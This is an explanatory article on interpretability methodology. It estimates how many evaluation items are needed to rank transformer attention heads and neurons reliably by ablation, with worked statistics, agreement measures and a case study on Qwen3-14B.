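# How many evaluation items are needed to rank attention heads and neurons reliably

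## What it means to rank model components

Ranking the components of a neural network means sorting them by how much performance changes when a researcher disables them one at a time. Researchers use these rankings to find the parts of a language model that carry out a task, or the parts they can delete to make the model smaller. Most rankings are based on a sample of perhaps a few dozen or a few hundred test items that represent a much larger collection. Whether other items would have given the same ranking depends partly on what the components are, how researchers measure them, and what counts as "the same".

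### Attention heads and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. For every token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its results to.

A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens and consists of attention heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head computes a set of weights over that token and the earlier ones, then sums information from them in proportion to the weights. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write this as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where the queries Q and keys K determine the weights, V holds the information that moves, and d is the dimension of a key. The other block, the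 MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token separately and consists of neurons. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and adds the result back to the stream along the neuron's own direction. Because heads and neurons all contribute by addition, a researcher can remove one and still run the rest of the model.

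In a much-studied example, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences in which one person gives something to another. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary". The paper traces most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads, including a few "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output.

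GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Qwen3-14B, a newer open model from Alibaba, has 1,600, with 40 in each of its 40 layers. These heads are not fully separate, because the 40 query heads in each layer share 8 sets of keys and values (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer (*Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, 2025), or 36,864 in total. The five models that Li and Subramani (2026) study in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have 2 to 4 billion parameters and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each. Some researchers rank edges, the connections between components. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 edges in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model.

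### Disabling a component

Disabling a component means overwriting its output while the model runs, and researchers differ on what to write in its place. Zero ablation writes zeros. Wang and colleagues found its results noisy and suggested this might be because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They preferred mean ablation, which writes the head's average output over a set of reference inputs. Their reference sentences had the same grammar but three unrelated names, so the average kept the grammatical information and removed the names. Resampling ablation writes the component's output from a single other input.

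Resampling is one form of activation patching, the technique of copying a component's output from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of the copy matters. Copying from a corrupted prompt into a clean run ("noising") reveals which components the behaviour needs, while copying from a clean prompt into a corrupted run ("denoising") reveals which components are enough to restore it. Suppose an output requires both A and B to carry the right information. Corrupting either one breaks the output, but restoring only one does nothing, so noising ranks A and B near the top and denoising ranks them at the bottom. If A and B are redundant, denoising ranks them near the top and noising ranks them at the bottom.

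All of this takes a separate run of the model for every component. Attribution patching avoids that by estimating the effect from a gradient, the rate at which performance changes as a component's output moves slightly:

estimated effect = (replacement output − original output) · gradient

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that the formula requires two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, regardless of the number of components. Because the formula is a linear approximation from a single point, it can be inaccurate. This happens, for instance, when a head's attention weights are already near their limit, where the gradient is almost flat even though a full replacement would change a lot.

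Using more items does not necessarily correct the errors in attribution patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, compared estimated with exact effects on GPT-2. They found that four components accounted for 80% of the error and that a component's error tended to recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more items does not remove an error that keeps the same sign, so a ranking by attribution patching could become perfectly stable and still differ from the exact one. A common compromise is to screen with gradients and then check the leading candidates exactly. Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, did this on Qwen3-14B. At each decision, Saha Roy screened all 1,600 heads with one backward pass, then ablated the top 40 plus the 16 that ranked highest overall so far, but calls the screen only moderately faithful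 to the exact effects.

### The metric

Ranking components also requires a measure of performance, such as accuracy, log-probability or logit difference. A language model gives every possible next token a raw number, the logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. Accuracy records only whether the right answer had the highest probability. Log-probability is the logarithm of the right answer's probability. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, such as Mary minus John.

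The same model can look quite different on the same task depending on the metric. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 of their sentences and measured an average logit difference of 3.56. The model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but gave the right name an average probability of only 49%.

A ranking of components depends on the metric used to measure their effects. Suppose ablating a head lowers the logit difference between Mary and John from 3.5 to 2.1. The head's effect is 1.4 by logit difference but zero by accuracy, if accuracy means choosing Mary over John, because the model still chooses Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that accuracy can hide real contributors in this way, and can also make one component seem responsible for the whole effect because it happened to change the answer. Probability has a different problem, because adding 2 to a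 logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Log-probability barely changes once the right answer is nearly certain. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most, though it can also mislead, because it changes when damage merely pushes the model towards uniform guessing. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP blocks in GPT-2 XL and found larger effects at one token position when they measured by probability than by logit difference.

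### From effects to a score

A component's score is its effect averaged over items. If e(i, j) is the effect of component i on item j, then over n items

score(i) = [e(i, 1) + e(i, 2) + … + e(i, n)] / n

and the ranking sorts components by this number. Sun defines the importance of an edge as the expected change in the metric over the whole distribution of inputs. An average over n items is an estimate of that quantity, and a different draw of items gives a different estimate.

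A component's score can depend on whether the researcher drops the signs of its effects before averaging them over items. A head that helps by 1 on half the items and hurts by 1 on the other half scores 0 if the signs are kept in the average, and 1 if they are dropped first. Kramár and colleagues drop the signs after averaging when they define a component's true contribution, but before averaging in their fast estimate. Wang and colleagues found two heads with negative effects, which directly reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

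A ranking also puts some components at the top even when none of them matters. Saha Roy ran the same head-scoring procedure at places in the text where the model had no decision to make, using a random letter as the "right answer". Even there, 309 heads scored as significantly positive and 282 as significantly negative. Saha Roy subtracted this background before ranking the heads.

Exact scores require one run of the model for each component on each item. For 1,000 items, that means 144,000 runs for the heads of GPT-2 small, 1.6 million for the heads of Qwen3-14B, and almost 37 million for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Researchers who want to know where in the text a neuron matters must also multiply by the number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model, for one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Individual runs can also require a lot of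 computation. The prompts in Saha Roy's study, in which the model assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records, are about 106,000 tokens long. People rank on subsets of items mainly to reduce this computation.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Someone who calls a ranking stable may mean that the whole order repeats on new items, from the most important component to the least. They may mean only that the top k components are the same ones, in any order. Or they may care about total effect: the components chosen on one sample do as much to the model as those chosen on another, even if the names on the list differ. (Whether a copy of the model retrained from another random seed would have the same important heads is a different question, which Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, and He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*,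 take up.)

Here is an invented model with six heads. The numbers are scores, in lost logit difference, on the full test set and on three small subsets.

| Head | Full test set | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| E | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
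| F | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Suppose the researcher wants the top two heads, which are A and B on the full test set. Subset 1 puts both in the top two but misorders the weak heads at the bottom. Subset 2 gives an almost correct ranking but swaps B with C, which are practically tied. In Subset 3, A drops to third place. That could easily happen if A has a huge effect on a few items and little on the rest, and the subset leaves out most of those few items.

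### Measuring agreement

Spearman's rank correlation compares two whole orders. With N components and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [N(N² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a component's ranks in the two lists. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Unrelated orders average 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(N − 1): about 0.45 for six heads, 0.08 for 144 and 0.025 for 1,600. A correlation of 0.4 means almost nothing for six heads and is far beyond chance for 144.

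Top-k overlap is the number of components that two top-k lists share. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared members by the number of members in either list. Applied to the invented heads, with each subset set against the full test set, the measures give:

| Agreement with the full test set | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Subset 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Top-2 overlap | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
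| Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Full-set effect of the chosen two | 2.52 | 2.50 | 1.02 |

Subset 1 has the worst correlation but the best selection. Subsets 2 and 3 have the same overlap, but the swap in Subset 2 loses less than 1% of the effect, while Subset 3 loses about 60%.

The last row adds up scores, but the effects of real heads are not additive. GPT-2 small has backup heads that take over name-moving when the usual heads are disabled, so disabling several heads together can do much more damage than their separate scores suggest. To measure a set's total effect, a researcher has to disable the whole set at once.

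Real measurements show the same divergence. When Saha Roy repeated the Qwen3-14B analysis with a short list of candidate codes in the prompt instead of all 5,651, the head rankings for three kinds of decision correlated with the old ones at only 0.55 to 0.63. Yet 31 or 32 of the top 40 heads were the same, and the top 40 did about as well as before at restoring the model's choice when Saha Roy copied their outputs into another patient's record. For one decision, the first letter of a code, a leading head dropped out of the top eight, and the share of the choice that the top eight restored fell from 0.67 to 0.47. Both the prompt and the model's written reasoning changed, so this is a harsher test than drawing new items of the same kind. The result still suggests why rank correlation can look poor for large models. Most of the 1,600 heads probably have effects near zero, so their order is due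 to noise, but their positions count as much in the correlation as those at the top.

Overlap should also be compared with the level expected by chance. If two lists of k are random draws from N components, each member of one list has a probability of k/N of being in the other, so the expected overlap is k²/N. Two random top-40 lists from 1,600 heads share one head on average, so an overlap of 31 is far above chance. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, two such lists share about 11 on average.

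For lists of equal size, the Jaccard index J converts to the shared fraction of either list:

shared fraction = 2J / (1 + J)

A Jaccard index of 0.561 therefore means that the lists share about 72% of their members. Li and Subramani report an average index of 0.56 between the circuits that one gradient-based method finds for two different tasks, and 0.23 between the circuits that two methods find for the same task. If the circuits were equal in size, they would share 72% and 37% of their components. These percentages are approximate because each circuit keeps whatever components recur in at least half of the examples, so the sizes can vary.

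## What statistics predicts about the number of items

A component's score is an average over a sample of items, so standard statistical theory predicts how far it will stray from the value that an unlimited supply of items would give. Write μ(i) for that value, the true effect of component i. Then

score(i) = μ(i) + noise(i)

If the items are independent random draws, the noise averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ(i)/√n, where n is the number of items and σ(i) is the standard deviation of the component's effect from item to item, so halving the noise takes four times as many items. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat the search for circuits as estimation of this kind and find that the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small often have a standard deviation close to half their mean. Whether a given amount of noise changes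 a ranking depends on how far apart the true effects are.

### Ordering two components

Suppose component A truly matters more than component B. On each item j, take the difference between their effects, d(j) = e(A, j) − e(B, j). Its true average is the gap g = μ(A) − μ(B). Let s be its standard deviation from item to item. Over n items, the average difference has mean g and standard deviation s/√n, and for large n the central limit theorem makes its distribution roughly normal. The sample puts B above A when the average difference falls below zero, which lies g√n/s standard deviations below the mean. To hold the probability of that at a chosen level, set g√n/s equal to z, the value that a normal table gives for that level, and solve for n:

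n = (z · s / g)²

For a 5% chance of misordering two components, z is 1.645. Lowering that chance to 1% raises z to 2.326, which doubles the number of items needed. Halving the gap between the two components' scores quadruples the number needed.

Take accuracy as the metric. The intact model's result on an item cancels when one effect is subtracted from the other, so d(j) simply compares the two ablated models. Say that ablating head A costs 2 percentage points more accuracy than ablating head B, and that the two ablated models differ in correctness on 6% of items. Then the model without B is right and the model without A is wrong on 4% of items, and the reverse holds on 2%. The difference d(j) is 1 on the 4%, −1 on the 2% and 0 everywhere else, so its variance is 0.06 − 0.02² = 0.0596, and

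n = 1.645² × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 403

About 400 items therefore give a 5% chance of misordering A and B. Only about 24 of those items affect the order, with roughly 16 favouring A and 8 favouring B.

Showing that a gap between two heads is statistically significant takes more items than ranking them correctly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for comparing two language models. It has the same form as the previous formula but replaces z with the sum of two z-values, one to limit false positives and one to limit missed gaps. For a test with a 5% false-positive rate that detects a real gap 80% of the time, the sum is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and heads A and B would need about 1,170 items. Miller's example, with a gap of 3 points and a variance of 1/9, needs 969 questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, offers a similar calculation,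 with a simulation for cases where shared item difficulty links the two models' results.

### Why to measure both on the same items

The variance of a difference depends on how the two quantities move together:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance is positive when both ablations tend to do damage on the same items. Measuring A and B on the same items then lowers s without extra computation.

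To show how many items this can save, suppose the intact model in the example has an accuracy of 83%. Ablating A turns 5% of items from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, leaving 79%. Ablating B turns 3% from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, leaving 81%. If a researcher tested the two ablated models on separate items and compared their raw accuracies, the variances would sum to 0.32, and each model would need about 2,160 items. Subtracting the intact model's result on each item first reduces the sum to 0.098 and the requirement to about 660 items for each head. Using the same items for both reduces it further to the 403 above, because some items change under both ablations and cancel out in the comparison.

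Testing A and B on the same items can also increase the number of items needed. If A matters only on one kind of item and B only on another, their effects have a negative covariance, which makes s larger than it would be on separate items.

For comparisons between whole models, Miller calculates that a correlation of 0.5 between their scores cuts the variance by a third. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb, the variance of the difference between two models' scores is about equal to the variance of one model's score alone, which is half of what it would be if the models answered separate items. Wang expects larger reductions between similar models in controlled experiments, and two copies of one model that each lack a single head are presumably very similar.

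A researcher has to find s by counting the items on which two ablated models disagree, because models with the same accuracy may disagree on many items or on none. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, compared results on benchmark questions with and without irrelevant text in front of them. For GPT-4.1 on one benchmark, average accuracy did not change, but the chance of a right answer on an individual question changed by 4.3 points on average, up on some questions and down on others. They changed the prompt rather than the model's components, but an ablation could also produce changes that cancel out in the average.

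### The same pair by log-probability

Suppose now that the researcher scores the same two heads by the log-probability of the right answer. Ablating A lowers it by 0.05 more than ablating B does, on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.30 from item to item. These are assumed values, chosen only to show the calculation:

n = (1.645 × 0.30 / 0.05)² ≈ 97

That is about a quarter of the number needed for accuracy. The number depends on the ratio g/s, which is 0.17 here and 0.08 for accuracy. The units don't matter, because multiplying every effect by ten multiplies both g and s by ten.

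A continuous metric tends to have the better ratio when an ablation shifts most items a little in the same direction. Accuracy changes only when a shift changes the answer, so 94% of items in the example contribute nothing to it. Miller calculates a related effect for a single model whose probability of the right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across true-or-false questions. Rounding each probability to right or wrong triples the variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. Using probabilities also removes the noise from sampling answers, which can be large when a model has to write them out. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that a typical pair of models must differ by 8 points for a significant paired result, but by only 2 to 4 points if the researcher averages over many answers per problem.

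Log-probability loses its advantage when a few items have very large effects. If an ablation lowers the right answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.0005, log-probability falls by 6.9, while accuracy counts at most one changed answer. If a handful of such items raised s from 0.30 to 0.90, the pair would need about 880 items, more than twice as many as with accuracy. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that different metrics can rank different components on top, so a metric that needs fewer items may produce a different ranking.

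### Separating a top ten from the rest

To identify the ten most important of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, a sample has to place each of the ten above each of the other 134, which makes 10 × 134 = 1,340 comparisons. The probability that at least one of them goes wrong cannot exceed the sum of their separate probabilities (statisticians call this the union bound). To keep the total below 5%, it is therefore enough to allow each pair 0.05/1,340, or about 0.004%. That raises z from 1.645 to 3.96. If every gap is 2 points and the noise is as before,

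n = 3.96² × 0.0596 / 0.02² ≈ 2,300

With the assumed log-probability values, the same requirement gives about 560 items.

So 1,340 times as many comparisons need only about six times as many items, because the normal curve falls off very fast in its tails. This estimate is also pessimistic. A top head that scores low in the sample by chance will fall below several others at once, and the union bound counts each of those as a separate failure. A real model also wouldn't have 1,340 equal gaps. If only 30 pairs near the boundary had gaps of 2 points, and the rest were too far apart to matter, about 1,300 items would be enough. *evalci* makes a similar correction when it compares many models, using Holm's procedure, which is somewhat less strict than dividing the error equally. It applies the procedure to every pair, including pairs a user might not have planned to report.

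To use any of these formulas, a researcher needs values for s and g beforehand. A pilot sample can supply a rough value of s, but it is a poor source for g because chance has usually inflated the highest of many noisy scores. It is safer to choose the smallest gap that would matter for the study's purpose and calculate n for that gap.

### Reliability of all the scores together

Researchers often want one number for the stability of the whole set of scores. They can get it by scoring every component twice, on two separate samples of n items each, and correlating the two sets of scores across components. Let T be the variance of the true effects across components. Let S be the variance of the noise on a single item, averaged over components, after removing any shift that an item gives to all components equally, since such a shift doesn't change their order.

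The noise in one sample is independent of the noise in the other, so the two scores share only the true effects, and their covariance is T. Each set of scores has variance T + S/n. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

r = T / (T + S/n)

The reliability r of scores based on n items rises towards 1 as n grows, and reaches 0.5 when n = S/T. The correlation between the scores and the true effects is higher, at √r.

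Psychologists have long used the same formula for tests, with people in place of components and test questions in place of items. In *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks*, Kadlec, Walsh and colleagues (2024) write it as R = L/(L + C), where L is the number of trials and C, which corresponds to S/T, is larger for tasks whose reliability rises more slowly as trials are added. They estimated R by splitting each person's trials into two separate batches of L trials, correlating the two sets of averages across people, and repeating this with 1,000 random splits.

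A reliability measured at one sample size predicts the reliability at any other. From the formula, S/T = n(1 − r)/r. Substituting that into the reliability for k times as many items gives

r(k) = k·r / [1 + (k − 1)·r]

which is the Spearman-Brown formula, published independently by Charles Spearman and William Brown in 1910. It is easier to use in the form r/(1 − r) = n·T/S, which shows that the ratio of r to 1 − r grows in proportion to the number of items. Suppose the reliability is 0.6 at 50 items. The ratio is then 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A reliability of 0.9 requires a ratio of 9, which is six times as large, so it takes about 300 items. The same ratio gives the other rows of this table:

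| Items | Predicted reliability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 0.90 |
| 630 | 0.95 |
| 3,300 | 0.99 |

A split-half correlation is easy to assign to the wrong row because it estimates the reliability of scores based on half the items. If a researcher splits 100 items into halves and finds a correlation of 0.6, then 0.6 is the estimated reliability of scores based on 50 items. The predicted reliability of scores based on all 100 is 0.75. *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations* makes the same point about psychological tasks and uses the Spearman-Brown formula to correct for it.

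Many pairs of components can still be misordered when reliability is high. Suppose two components are measured on the table's 300 items, and their noise is independent and of average size, so that s² = 2S. If their true effects differ by one standard deviation of the true effects across components, the sample misorders them 1.7% of the time. If they differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, it misorders them 42% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

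Scores can be reliable even when most of the ranking is not. For example, if four of 144 heads have a true effect of 1, the other 140 have none, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per item, the formula gives a reliability of 0.92 at 100 items. The four heads with an effect almost always rank highest, but noise determines the order of the other 140, so the rank correlation between two such samples would be only about 0.08. A researcher who looked only at the rank correlation would conclude that 100 items were useless, even though they are enough to identify the four heads.

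### Why the top settles before the tail

In that example, the top heads' effects are far larger than the rest. A less extreme version of this pattern occurs whenever a few components have large effects and most have small ones, because the large effects are widely spaced and the small ones are close together. In *Modeling the variability of rankings*, Hall and Miller (2010) treated the true effects as random draws from a distribution and worked out how many ranks, counting from the top, are exactly right when estimated from n observations.

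If the distribution of effects has light tails, like the normal or the exponential, the number of correct top ranks grows only about as fast as n^(1/4), where n is the number of items. Doubling the number of correct ranks therefore takes roughly 16 times as many items. The number of components being ranked has almost no effect on this rate. If the distribution has heavier tails, very large effects are more common and more of the top ranks are correct. In that case, ranking more components also increases the number of correct ranks.

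One of Hall and Miller's simulations ranks 125 things, close to the 144 heads in GPT-2 small, using 500 observations of each. The true effects are exponentially distributed, and the standard deviation of the noise is 3.5 times that of the effects. The top-ranked thing was correct in 91% of runs. The first four or five were all in the right order in 42%, and the first eight or nine in only 6%. By the formula above, the reliability of these scores is 0.98.

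Identifying the top items in any order is easier than ranking them, but it can still take a lot of data. Hall and Miller ranked 2,000 genes by how strongly they distinguished tumours from healthy tissue. They resampled the 62 tissue samples to estimate what larger studies would find. With 62 samples, the top gene was correct 25% of the time and the set of the top four 2%. With 250 samples, the figures were 49% and 19%. When they kept only 500 or 1,000 of the genes, the chance of finding the right top four with 250 samples hardly changed, which agrees with their theory for light tails.

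Components are hard to rank when their effects spread evenly over a limited range, because no wide gaps separate the top ones. Hall and Miller show that in this case, with independent noise, n must grow faster than the square of the number of components, p, to identify even the top one reliably, and faster than the fourth power to get the whole order right. The fourth power comes from the closest pair. When p effects are scattered uniformly at random over a range, neighbours are typically about 1/p apart, but the two closest are only about 1/p² apart, and the n needed to separate two components grows as the inverse square of the gap between them.

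### Near-ties

If two components have exactly equal true effects, adding items never makes their order reliable, because a new sample is always as likely to rank one first as the other. A reliable order is possible in principle when the effects differ slightly, but it may take more items than anyone has. If heads A and B differed by 0.2 points of accuracy instead of 2, and the ablated models still disagreed on 6% of items, reducing the chance of misordering them to 5% would take about 40,600 items.

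The number of items needed from a 5,000-item test set depends on what the researcher wants the ranking to describe. If the items stand for a wider population, even the full set can't reliably rank heads or neurons whose scores differ by less than about 0.6 points. If the researcher cares only about the order on those 5,000 items, the full set gives it exactly, and a subset gets closer to it as the subset grows. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance of the average by (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the size of the full set and n is the size of the subset. For the 2-point gap, this lowers the requirement slightly, from 403 to 373 items. For the 0.2-point gap, the subset would need about 4,450 items, so the researcher might as well use all 5,000.

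Using the pair formula, a near-tie can be defined in practice as any gap smaller than z · s/√n. Swapping two nearly tied components, such as heads B and C in the invented model, may barely reduce the total effect.

### Why neurons need more items than heads

GPT-2 small has 256 times as many neurons as heads, but the extra comparisons account for only a small part of the difference in how many items they need. Separating the top 100 neurons from the rest involves about 3.7 million pairs, and the union bound raises z to 5.56. If the gaps and noise were the same as for heads, 4,600 items would be enough, twice as many as for the top ten heads.

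But the gaps are unlikely to be the same. If 256 times as many components are spread evenly over the same range, neighbours are 256 times closer together, and ordering a typical neighbouring pair takes 256², or about 65,000, times as many items. Getting the complete order right would take about 4 billion times as many by Hall and Miller's fourth-power rule, so we shouldn't expect a full ranking of neurons to settle.

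The noise may shrink along with the effects, since disabling one neuron usually disturbs the model less than disabling a whole head. If both shrink by the same factor, that factor cancels in s/g, but the effects are still more crowded because more components share the range. Neurons that respond only to particular kinds of text are also harder to rank, because their effects are concentrated on a few items, which makes s large compared with the average effect. For a top 100, the number of items needed depends on whether a small group of neurons has clearly larger effects than the rest. If it does, a few thousand items may be plenty. Researchers can also reduce the total by testing the clear cases on few items and using most of the items for components near the boundary.

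### Confidence intervals for ranks

A researcher who has already computed a ranking can ask which ranks each component could plausibly have. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe a method and a software package for this, which they illustrate with countries ranked by students' test scores. The method works from differences between scores:

1. For every pair of components, estimate the difference between their scores and its standard error. The standard error takes account of any correlation between the two scores, so it keeps the benefit of using the same items.
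2. Build confidence intervals for all the differences, wide enough to cover every true difference at once with 95% probability. To find the width, simulate normal noise with the estimated variances and correlations many times, record the largest standardised difference in each simulation, and take the value that 95% of them stay below.
3. For each component, count how many others are clearly above it and how many are clearly below it. With p components, a above and b below, its rank lies between a + 1 and p − b.

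In the invented model with six heads, suppose that 100 items happen to give exactly the full-set scores and that the heads' noise is independent. If the difference between any two heads has a standard deviation of 0.6 per item, its standard error over 100 items is 0.06. For six heads, the intervals must extend 2.85 standard errors, or 0.17, to each side.

| Head | Score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
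| A | 2.00 | 1 |
| B | 0.52 | 2 to 3 |
| C | 0.50 | 2 to 3 |
| D | 0.06 | 4 to 6 |
| E | 0.04 | 4 to 6 |
| F | 0.02 | 4 to 6 |

One hundred items are enough to establish three groups, but not the order within any of them. Separating B from C by this standard would take about 7,300 items.

The package can also list every component that might belong to the top k. For the top two, the list is A, B and C. The list has at least k members and usually more, and a shorter list means the items separate the components better. Someone interested in a single head can use narrower intervals, which only have to cover the differences involving that head. *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018) obtains intervals for all ranks from Tukey's test, an older method for comparing many averages, and gives a set of ranks to components whose true effects are tied.

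Exact ties are common when heads are scored by accuracy. On 400 items, accuracy moves in steps of 0.25 percentage points, so in a ranking of 144 heads, many will have identical scores. The researcher then has to choose a rule for ties, such as giving all the tied heads the middle rank, or the software will order them arbitrarily.

### What can go wrong with the bootstrap

A more popular way to estimate the uncertainty of a rank is the bootstrap, which resamples the same items with replacement, recomputes the ranking each time, and measures how much each component's rank changes. *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (Hall and Miller, 2009) shows that this misjudges the uncertainty when components are nearly tied, because the resampled score gaps vary around the observed gap, which contains noise as large as the gap itself.

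When two components, A and B, have exactly equal true effects, each has a 50% chance of ranking higher on new items. But if A happens to lead by one standard error in the current sample, it will also lead in about 84% of resamples of those items, and the researcher will think the order is fairly safe. One of the two components leads by at least one standard error in about a third of all samples.

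Hall and Miller propose drawing smaller resamples, of m items, with m much smaller than n. The resampling noise is then large compared with an accidental gap. If m is a sixteenth of n, A leads in about 60% of resamples instead of 84%, which is closer to the truth. But real, modest gaps also look less certain, and the researcher has to choose m. For problems with very many components, such as genes, Hall and Miller also found that the ordinary bootstrap can mislead because every component receives the same resampled items. They suggest resampling each component separately, even when the components are not strictly independent. For heads measured on the same items, however, this would ignore the covariance that makes paired comparisons precise.

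### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas above all assume that items are independent, but items built from the same template or passage tend to give similar effects. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error, so the same precision would require nine times as many items. The increase was smaller on the other two benchmarks Miller checked.

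They also assume that the average over items is roughly normal. This is most doubtful at the error probabilities the union bound requires, a few in 100,000, because the normal approximation becomes accurate in the middle of a distribution with far fewer items than in the far tails. For the same reason, Hall and Miller's theorem about the top ranks limits how often the noise may take extreme values, and the limit is stricter the faster the number of components grows relative to the number of items.

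Heavy tails are the most serious problem, because a sample can miss them. Suppose head A lowers log-probability by 3 on 1% of items and does nothing on the rest, while head B lowers it by 0.02 on every item. The true mean effects are 0.03 and 0.02, so A should rank above B. But a sample of 100 items has a 37% chance of including none of the items that A affects. In that case, A's measured effect is zero, B ranks higher, and the estimated standard deviation of the difference is also zero. The pair formula would then imply that a single item was enough. With the true standard deviation of 0.30, the formula gives about 2,400 items.

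Concentrated effects of this sort do occur. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with irrelevant context, the tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that worsened most together accounted for 88% of the total change. Ranking by the median effect instead of the mean would reduce the influence of extreme items, and Hall and Miller's results for the top ranks carry over to medians under slightly different conditions. But using medians would also change what the ranking measures. Head A has a median effect of zero, so it would rank below B however many items the researcher used.

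## Experiments that repeat the ranking on resampled items

The formulas for the number of items require a noise level and a gap, and estimates of both from a small sample can be badly wrong. Researchers can avoid assuming either value by ranking the same components again on other items and measuring how much the ranking changes.

A researcher with n items can split them in half and rank the heads or neurons on each half. The two rankings share no items, but each uses only n/2 items. If more items are available, ranking again on n new ones gives a fairer comparison. The bootstrap compares rankings on resamples of the original n items.

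Some of these designs make rankings look less reliable than others do. Let σ² be the variance of a component's effect across items. The difference between the component's two scores has a variance of 4σ²/n when n items are split in half, 2σ²/n with two fresh sets of n items, and about 2σ²/n with two bootstrap samples of n items. Split halves therefore understate how well two rankings on n items each would agree, while two bootstrap samples should agree about as well as two fresh sets of the same size.

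Of five studies from 2026 that repeat a ranking or a selection on different items, only one, on image classifiers, measures agreement over a range of sample sizes. Another compares two sizes in a single case. The other three test only one size each, so readers have to calculate how many items are needed from their results.

### A background that repeats in every sample

Rankings from two samples can agree for reasons unrelated to the behaviour under study. Ablating some heads changes the logits on almost any input, so those heads score high on every sample.

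Saha Roy measured this background in Qwen3-14B at "NULL events", where the model had no diagnosis code to choose. Even there, 591 of the 1,600 heads (37%) had significant effects. The significance test aims to keep false discoveries to 5% of the significant heads, or about 30, so most of these effects were probably real. Using more items would not remove them and would probably increase the number of significant heads.

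Saha Roy treated this as a noise floor and subtracted it before ranking the heads. No head differed significantly between the two halves of the NULL events, which suggests that the background was much the same in both.

A background that repeats across the two halves also inflates split-half correlations, because T in the formula r = T/(T + S/n) includes any variance the halves share. Suppose the effects specific to a decision have a variance of 1 across heads, the background adds an independent variance of 3, and the noise in each half has a variance of 1. The raw scores then correlate at 4/5, or 0.80, and removing the background lowers the correlation to 1/2, or 0.50. A researcher who subtracts a background should also split the items used to estimate it, because an estimation error common to both halves would raise the correlation again.

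Subtraction changes what the ranking measures. For decisions about the first letter of a code, ablating the 40 lowest-ranked heads removed 0.89 of the model's preference for its choice, compared with 1.24 for the top 40 and 0.04 for 40 random heads. (Values above 1 mean that the preference reversed.) Saha Roy attributes the 0.89 to heads with large general effects, which subtraction can push to the bottom of the ranking. That placement is useful for finding heads specific to the decision, but not for choosing which heads to delete.

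### One ranking for many documents

The same study shows how few items are available when a researcher wants a separate ranking for each document. Saha Roy used 100 written traces of the model's reasoning about 94 hospital records. The traces contain 2,064 decisions about the first letter of a code, or about 21 per trace, and 7,688 decisions about later characters, or about 77 per trace.

If all first-letter decisions were alike, a head's score from one trace would be about ten times as noisy as its score from all 100 traces, since noise shrinks with the square root of the number of decisions. Splitting a trace in half to check its ranking would leave about ten decisions in each half to rank 1,600 heads. Saha Roy concluded that each trace had too few decisions to identify a separate set of heads for it, and used one set for all traces.

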